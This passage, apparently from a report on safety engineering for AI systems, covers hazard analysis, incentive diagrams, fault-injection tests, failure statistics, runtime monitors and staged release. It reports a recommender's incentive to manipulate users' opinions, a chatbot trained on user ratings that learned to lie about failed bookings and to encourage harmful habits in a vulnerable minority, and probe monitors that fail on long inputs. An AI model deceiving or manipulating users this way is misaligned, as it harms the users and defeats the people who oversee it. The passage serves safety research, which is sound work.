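Companies can combine the methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes using FMEA, fault trees and STPA for driverless cars, and suggests that STPA may be better for finding dangerous interactions between components. Waymo also developed its own analysis for the software that decides how a car behaves, because existing methods did not always meet its needs.

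### Applying STPA to a learned policy

In the charging example, the analyst could read the rule and see which information it didn't use. This isn't possible with a trained neural network, because its decisions depend on many numbers that have no individual meaning. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps STPA's losses, hazards and four types of unsafe action but replaces the analysis of the controller with experiments. It divides the agent's mission into phases and tests each phase under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and motor delays.

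The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and deliver within half a metre of its target. They trained it on the whole mission for 20 million steps with proximal policy optimization. They then divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance.

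Each of the four types of unsafe action is a specific behaviour to look for in the drone: failing to avoid an obstacle, swerving when there is none, reacting too late or reacting with too little force. The table shows how often the drone got past a single tree as the wind increased.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
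| 18 | 40% |

The researchers attributed the failures in winds of 9 metres per second mainly to corrections that were too weak or too strong. Without wind, a cluster of three trees reduced the success rate to 90 per cent.

In still air, the easiest test, the drone got past the tree every time but came closer than 0.25 metres, which the researchers had listed as a hazard. It was lucky that nothing worse followed. The researchers still concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second.

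The samples were also small, with 20 flights each in still air and at 9 metres per second. A drone that crashes on one flight in ten would complete 20 flights without a crash about one time in eight. Eleven successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 32 to 77 per cent, a range that includes the result for the strongest wind. That wind also exceeded the drone's speed limit, so some of the failures in it may be due to that limit rather than to what the drone had learned.

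In response to the analysis, the researchers added training stages with increasing wind, each 3 million steps long, and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. But they left the results for the retrained drone to future work. The penalty could itself have side effects. For example, the drone might learn to fly so far around trees that it no longer reaches its target. Repeating the tests would have shown whether the changes worked and whether they had created a new problem.

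*RL-STPA* also doesn't compare its tests with a standard evaluation. A developer who simply flew the drone in stronger wind would have found the same drop in success. The four questions may help a developer decide which disturbances to try and how to interpret the failures, but the study doesn't measure this. The method also needs a trained agent, so developers can't use it as early as an analysis on paper. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the mission into phases relies on expert judgement, that they can't guarantee finding every hazard, and that a simulator may lack dangers found in a real forest.

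### Analysing how people build and use AI

Some side effects arise from interactions between an AI system and the people around it, so a diagram of the software alone can't show them. *From Silos to Systems* presents a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which extends STPA's control structure to developers, managers and users. Rismani and her co-authors developed it from three cases: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an artificial pancreas that uses reinforcement learning, and image generators that film-makers use for storyboards. They drew three diagrams for each case, covering different stages of development and use.

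The warning system in the first case predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before doctors suspect it. If the system raises too many false alarms, doctors may start to ignore them and then miss a true one. The prediction model could pass an accuracy test and still create this danger, because the harm depends on how doctors respond. The diagram depends on hospital policy, since doctors control the use of the system if they are allowed to ignore an alarm, but the system partly controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it.

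In the artificial pancreas, a learning agent sets the size and timing of insulin doses, a pump delivers them, and a monitor reports the patient's glucose level. The hazards are doses that are too large or too small. For this stage alone, researchers identified 17 unsafe control actions and seven scenarios that could lead to them.

Some scenarios involve broken parts, such as a damaged pump, which an FMEA would list too. In another scenario, the monitor measures glucose more often or less often than expected. The monitor and pump could then both be working as their makers intended while the agent responds to readings older than its designers assumed. A separate analysis of the agent's training considered a reward that favours quick drops in glucose at the expense of the patient's long-term health.

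The image-generator case is the furthest from traditional safety engineering. Its first diagram shows how a company prepares training data. A responsible-AI team sets requirements for the data, and a product team designs filters to meet them. The researchers derived 22 unsafe actions from four commands. In one scenario, the responsible-AI team has too many reviews to complete and delivers its requirements late. Because of this delay, the product team goes ahead with old filters and harmful images enter the training data, even though every team has followed its procedure.

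Each analysis of the image generators took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, not counting the eight interviews and the 15-participant workshop that had supplied the information. A company would also have to repeat the work when its model, teams or users changed.

The guideline has had only limited testing. The researchers taught an early version to students in a graduate course, presented it in workshops and revised it in response to feedback. They don't report how many hazards the students found, or whether students who analysed the same system agreed, which matters because the analyst chooses what to include in the diagram. They recognize this weakness and recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

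*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that, for the most capable AI models, STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss.

### Has an analysis predicted a hazard?

According to Leveson, engineers can use STPA early in development to find "unknown unknowns" that they previously discovered only in operation. The clearest evidence would be a hazard that analysts wrote down before release and that later occurred, but none of the comparisons above includes one. They count requirements or hazards on paper, and the drone tests measured failures of an existing agent.

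A pilot study at Google comes closer. Falzone and Thomas published it in 2021, and Mylius describes it briefly. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of a service's reliability. If the analysis had come first, fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But this is a judgement in hindsight. People who know how an incident happened can easily recognize its cause in a list of defects, and they may overestimate how much attention that entry would have received beforehand.

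Waymo's experience is also a reason for caution. The company was using STPA in 2020, five years before its cars' confirmation requests overwhelmed its remote staff during the San Francisco blackout. Perhaps nobody analysed these requests, or the analysis missed a citywide surge, or the company knew of the risk and accepted it. The remedy depends on which of these happened, because a better method helps only with hazards that the analysts failed to see.

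In a fair test of design-stage hazard analysis, analysts would finish a dated list of hazards before release and then compare it with the incidents of the following years. They should also state the conditions under which they expect each hazard and rank the hazards by importance, because someone who lists 100 vague scenarios can almost certainly claim that one came true. Two teams could also analyze the same design with different methods to show whether one method finds more of the hazards that later occur.

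The image-generator case contains one candidate for such a test. Besides known dangers, the researchers suggested that filters based on English words could influence how the language changes, an effect they believed nobody had recognized before. They gave no evidence of this, but linguists could look for it.

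## Models and tests that expose side effects before release

Hazard analysis finds only problems that someone thinks to ask about. A diagram of what affects an agent's reward can reveal more, because it shows where the agent could gain by changing something its designers wanted left alone. Once the agent is running, experiments on its individual mechanisms can also trigger side effects that nobody predicted.

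### Drawing an agent's incentives

A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes with arrows between them. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, a utility node for something it tries to maximize, and a chance node for anything else that matters, such as a user's mood. An arrow means one thing directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes whatever the arrow comes from before it chooses.

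Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to work out what an agent has an incentive to control. By their definition, the incentive exists for a variable X if the agent's choice changes its expected utility through its effect on X alone. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when its arrows form a path

decision → … → X → … → utility

The main example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions.

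In a hypothetical example, a user sees ten posts. If all are neutral, each has a 10 per cent chance of a click, which gives 1 click on average. If all are inflammatory, the first has only an 8 per cent chance, but it angers the user, and each of the next nine then has a 15 per cent chance. The inflammatory posts therefore bring 1.43 clicks on average.

Everitt and his co-authors remove the path by changing the reward. A separate model predicts whether the user, with their original opinions, would click on each post, and the system is rewarded for the predicted clicks. Ten neutral posts then give a reward of 1, and ten inflammatory posts give 0.8. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but this doesn't increase the system's reward.

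The redesign works only if the model predicts the original user's clicks. If engineers retrain the click model every month on recent clicks, the posts change users' opinions, which change the training data and therefore the predictions. This restores the path from posts through opinions to predicted clicks, but a diagram that omits the retraining would not show it.

A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If the later inflammatory posts had a 10 per cent chance of a click instead of 15, all ten would bring 0.98 clicks and the neutral posts would bring more, but the diagram would be the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that the designer has to know the causal relationships and that diagrams don't handle relationships that change over time well.

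The criterion describes the best possible policy, so it can't predict what a learning agent will discover, or in what order. It also misses harm that doesn't benefit the agent. In the diagram, no path to the moving robot's reward passes through the vase, so the diagram shows no incentive to control the vase, but the robot still knocks it over because it is in the way.

### An incentive that appears when the training method changes

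An agent can also fail to act on an incentive that the diagram correctly shows. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is the change that a learner causes in its own later inputs. This change is not always bad. For example, a good collision alarm leads to fewer collisions in its later data.

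An incentive for a behaviour is called "present" if the behaviour would improve the agent's score, and "revealed" if the agent would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. Designers sometimes hide an incentive deliberately by setting the discount factor γ to 0, so that the agent is trained to maximise only its immediate reward and has no reason to change its future surroundings.

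Krueger and his co-authors built two unit tests to find out whether an incentive stays hidden. Each is an environment small enough that an agent will almost certainly act on any incentive its training reveals. In one, the agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
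| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. With the discount factor γ set to 0, only the current round's reward counts, so the agent should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it has learned to improve its own future conditions.

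The other test uses supervised learning. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one number stops the other from varying in the next round. If both have a variance of 1, always predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Always predicting just above 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the other number's error of 1, which lowers the total to about 1.25.

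Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. The researchers then added meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm adjusts how an inner one learns. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly changes the learners' settings. The learners often failed when the population was large, and more frequent replacement also made failure more likely.

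The reward was unchanged, and each learner still had a γ of 0. But the outer algorithm compared scores at the end of an interval, when learners that had happened to cooperate were receiving the benefits. It copied those learners, so cooperation spread even though no learner had planned for it.

Some populations failed even when replacement followed every round, so looking further ahead can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to score well. To separate the two causes, the researchers tried an outer algorithm that learned from the total reward over an interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

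The researchers also tried Q-learning with a γ of 0 and no meta-learning. If the previous action were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent usually repeats its last action, so most of its defections follow a defection and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, but only after the researchers gave it a favourable first round and an artificial memory of a bad defection. The result shows that Q-learning can fail the test, but is weak evidence of how often it would.

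The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so another learner receives the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced failures to nearly the level seen without meta-learning. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Krueger and his co-authors suggest that context swapping suits this environment badly because the copies of it diverge, so behaviour that is good in one may be poor in another.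 They designed the simulation so that users would change in these ways, so the experiment shows that meta-learning can increase such changes but not how often it does so on real sites.

Developers can add an outer loop without thinking of it as meta-learning. A company that runs five versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks is also selecting for whatever that version did to its users. A unit test of one version would miss this, so the test also has to cover the selection step.

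### Later tests on language models

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which seems to give them no reason to influence later inputs. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) raises the speculative possibility that a model could come to reason that it should cooperate with future copies of itself. It might then do worse on one example to make later ones more predictable, as in the supervised unit test.

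The evidence is firmer for models that train on user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

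In another setting, users described harmful habits, and a minority gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged those habits. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged only their habits. A tester who sampled 100 users at random would have about a 13 per cent chance of missing this group entirely, and an average over all users would hide most of the harm.

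Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after this training, and they showed none with the 2 per cent minority. Adding safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then began to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

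Williams and colleagues simulated users with language models and call one of their four settings unrealistic, so their results don't predict how often training on real ratings would produce manipulation. The results are good evidence that a general benchmark can miss behaviour that depends on who is asking. The researchers recommend inspecting answers to the kinds of conversation used in training.

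### Disturbing one mechanism at a time

Engineers who know which mechanisms an agent contains can design tests for the side effects each one tends to produce. The table lists five such tests for the delivery robots.

| Test | Example | Patterns it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a mechanism off | Remove the bonus for smooth driving | Harm that the mechanism causes, or a second function that nobody recorded |
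| Add delay | Make the camera readings three steps old | Oscillation, repeated actions |
| Overload a queue | Send 300 requests for help at once | Starvation, overload that outlasts its cause |
| Repeat a signal | Send the same false battery warning every second | Overreaction to frequent signals, accumulated corrections |
| Run many copies | Start 12 robots together with full batteries | Synchronized demand, feedback between agents |

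Switching a mechanism off is the most direct test of what it causes. It can also measure the strength of a feedback loop. If a disturbance shifts a quantity by 1 with the loop cut and by 4 with it closed, the loop gain is 0.75. The comparison has to remove the mechanism being tested. OpenAI's comparison with and without the Nerdy prompt left the Nerdy reward in place.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) switched off safeguards in software that lets an agent change records such as support tickets. If the connection fails during a change, the agent can't tell whether the change went through, and retrying may make it twice. With its safeguards on, the software logs actions, gives each one an identifier so the target system can recognize a repeat, and checks with the target system after a crash.

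In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, simpler versions repeated the change in 117 cases, and the full version never did. Without the check after a crash, the software could not determine whether the change had happened in all 100 crashes that followed a change. It still made no repeated changes, so a tester who counted only repeats would have concluded that the check was unnecessary.

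The safeguards had side effects too. The full version had about a seventh of the simplest version's throughput. It also required stored evidence to finish an action, so when Xu made the evidence files fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. This single-author study has not been peer-reviewed and used a small artificial target system. One of its variants removed four related parts at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

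Testing mechanisms one at a time can miss harm that occurs only when two of them operate together. Four mechanisms have 16 on/off combinations, few enough to test, but 20 have more than a million. Testers then have to choose combinations of mechanisms that act on the same quantity.

Delay tests can measure a safety margin as well as find a fault. A robot that corrects half of its measured distance from the centre line at each step stays stable with two steps of delay, but its swings grow with three. By increasing the delay until the robot fails, the designer learns how much slower the camera could become. For language-model agents, *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a system that delays the responses of a chosen tool or model, so developers can rerun the same task with and without the delay. In a later set of trials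 with lost or delayed responses, Xu's simpler software repeated the change in 66 of 100 cases and the full version in none.

An overload test has to continue after the load returns to normal. If Huang and Liu had ended their experiment with the burst, they could not have shown that the servers stayed degraded afterward. Similarly, a test that repeats a signal has to let the mechanism reset between signals, as MCAS did.

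Tests with many copies of an agent matter most when the copies share a scarce resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), language-model agents competed for limited capacity. Larger models overloaded it 72.5 per cent of the time and smaller ones 53.8 per cent, so an upgrade that improves each agent could make the group perform worse. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that overload fell almost to zero when resources were abundant, so a test with spare capacity would miss the problem. Agents can also use too little of a resource, as *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports.

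People may respond differently from copies of the agent. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes experiments with 480 people in 36 groups. People-only groups stayed split almost evenly between two roads. When people shared the roads with AI agents, they increasingly took the road the agents avoided. This lowered the total cost of congestion but divided it unequally between people and agents, so a simulation with only agents would have given the wrong forecast.

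### Where to look for failures

A test can cause a failure that nobody notices. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or altered messages between language-model agents in more than 29,000 runs. Of the 8,335 failed tasks with complete records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign of failure. The share was 76.2 per cent when part of a message was missing, because the rest still looked like a normal message and the next agent accepted it.

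Where the faults occurred also mattered. When they affected requests or observations early in a task, three ways of organizing the agents had success rates within 0.7 percentage points of each other. When a message with the final evidence was lost, a flat organization had a success rate about 66 points higher than the other two, mainly because the agent that needed the evidence could still get it by another route. A tester who disturbed only the early messages would have missed this difference.

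Changing the organization rescued 19 to 27 per cent of the failed tasks, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) also concludes that using a larger model doesn't make an agent fault-tolerant. Its tests imitate permanent, temporary and intermittent faults from 1,774 collections of software that connects models to tools. The distinction matters because retrying can fix a temporary fault but only adds load when the fault is permanent.

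Faults are more likely in longer tasks. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets a chance of failure for each tool step instead of each task. At 10 per cent per step, a ten-step task has at least one fault about 65 per cent of the time. The study separately tests tool results that are wrong but plausible, which raise no error message.

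### How little a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

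Mechanical and electrical engineers often plan tests so that a device passes only if it never fails, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024). The method suits modest reliability targets. For example, an engineer who wants 90 per cent confidence that a device works at least 90 per cent of the time needs only 22 runs without a failure.

A language model may have a small chance of giving a harmful answer to a question even if its first few answers are safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these small chances to predict the risk of failure across a much larger set of questions. It measures the chance for each test question, observes how the largest values grow as the number of questions increases, and extends the trend. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of the misuse tests. That is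 accurate enough to help decide whether to expect one failure or a thousand, but the forecast doesn't account for kinds of questions that are absent from the sample.

All these calculations become unreliable when runs share a cause of failure. For example, a fleet of 1,000 cars might work perfectly on ordinary days but all fail during a blackout, which occurs on one day in 1,000. If a company tests the whole fleet for 100 days, it has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no blackout. If it sees none and treats the 100,000 car-days as independent, it will put the failure rate below 0.003 per cent. The true rate is 0.1 per cent, more than 30 times as high.

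Copies of a language model are exposed to this problem because they may interpret the same message in the same way. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the number of uses by the measured failure rate, and warns that this assumes independent runs. A large number of trials can also include few distinct cases. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, but all of them reused 96 model responses, which contained 42 different proposals. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that a shared feed made agents' posts more alike, and warns against counting every post as an independent sample.

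Creating the trigger on purpose is more informative. A company that simulates a blackout learns in one afternoon that every car fails, and can take the frequency of blackouts from the electricity supplier's records. Multiplying that frequency by the share of cars that fail gives the overall failure rate. This works only for triggers that someone has thought of, so the hazard list from the design stage remains useful.

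### Monitors and fallback controllers

Tests cannot rule out rare failures, so designers also prepare to catch them during use. A runtime monitor tracks the agent's behavior and raises an alarm or blocks an action. Some monitors for language models are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that such probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, so a probe that does well on short test questions may fail on agents' longer tasks.

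Other monitors compare a model's behaviour before and after a change. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that examines answers one after another and limits the chance of a false alarm. Designers can set how large a change to tolerate. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts, but a sample of that size would probably contain no example of a habit that appears in one answer in 10,000.

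Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. When OpenAI's first check detected the goblins, the company saw little reason for alarm. If it had agreed on a limit in advance, it would have had to make a decision, but it might also have investigated many harmless words.

A fallback controller takes over when the monitor detects danger. It is usually simpler than the main controller, so engineers can analyse it more thoroughly. It must also take over in time. A delivery robot that drives towards a staircase at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, the robot covers another 0.4 metres, so the monitor must start reacting at least 1.4 metres from the edge. If a busy processor slows the reaction to 0.5 seconds, the robot needs 2 metres in total and will drive over the edge if the threshold is still 1.4 metres.

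Engineers need a separate rule for when the main controller resumes. If it resumes as soon as the robot has stopped, it may drive the robot towards the stairs again, and the two controllers will alternate. The rule can prevent this by returning control only once the robot has a new route or is well clear of the edge.

For a language-model agent, the fallback is often to stop and ask a person. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes handing over to a person when the agent's confidence is too low. This handover doesn't help when an agent is confidently wrong, and many agents may need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in December 2025. A fallback also needs information the fault hasn't affected. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, recovering lost evidence worked while another source remained available but failed when the same fault affected every source.

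### Staged release

In a staged release, developers give a new version to a small share of users, watch for problems and then expand. This limits the harm from faults that appear quickly, but is less effective against rare ones. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses and the first stage has 10,000 uses a day, developers have only a 50 per cent chance of seeing it within a week. After full release, with a million uses a day, it would occur about ten times daily.

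The measure of success has to be independent of the mechanism being tested. The user ratings in OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update were not. Long-term ratings, or an expert's judgement of whether the advice was good, would have taken longer to collect but would have been less likely to have the same flaw as the mechanism.

Some side effects also appear only with a large number of agents. Waymo, for example, grew gradually and still had no warning of its backlog of requests to remote staff in San Francisco. Releasing a version to every car in one district tests for such faults better than releasing it to 1 per cent of the cars in every city, because cars in one district meet the same dark traffic lights. The company would also have to reduce the remote staff in proportion to the number of cars, or someone would always be free to answer.

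A fault that develops slowly may not appear during any stage of a gradual release. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested behaved safely for 60 rounds before it began to grant unreasonable refunds, so it would have passed a stage of 50 rounds. To catch such faults, developers can keep a small group of users on the old version after full release and continue to compare the two, though this requires running both.

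Restoring the old version of a model doesn't remove text the new version has already written, such as the mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's training data. This is a problem for staged release, which relies on developers being able to undo a change. Developers who want to reverse such effects need to record which version produced each piece of training data, and keep new output out of the next model's training until the trial is over.
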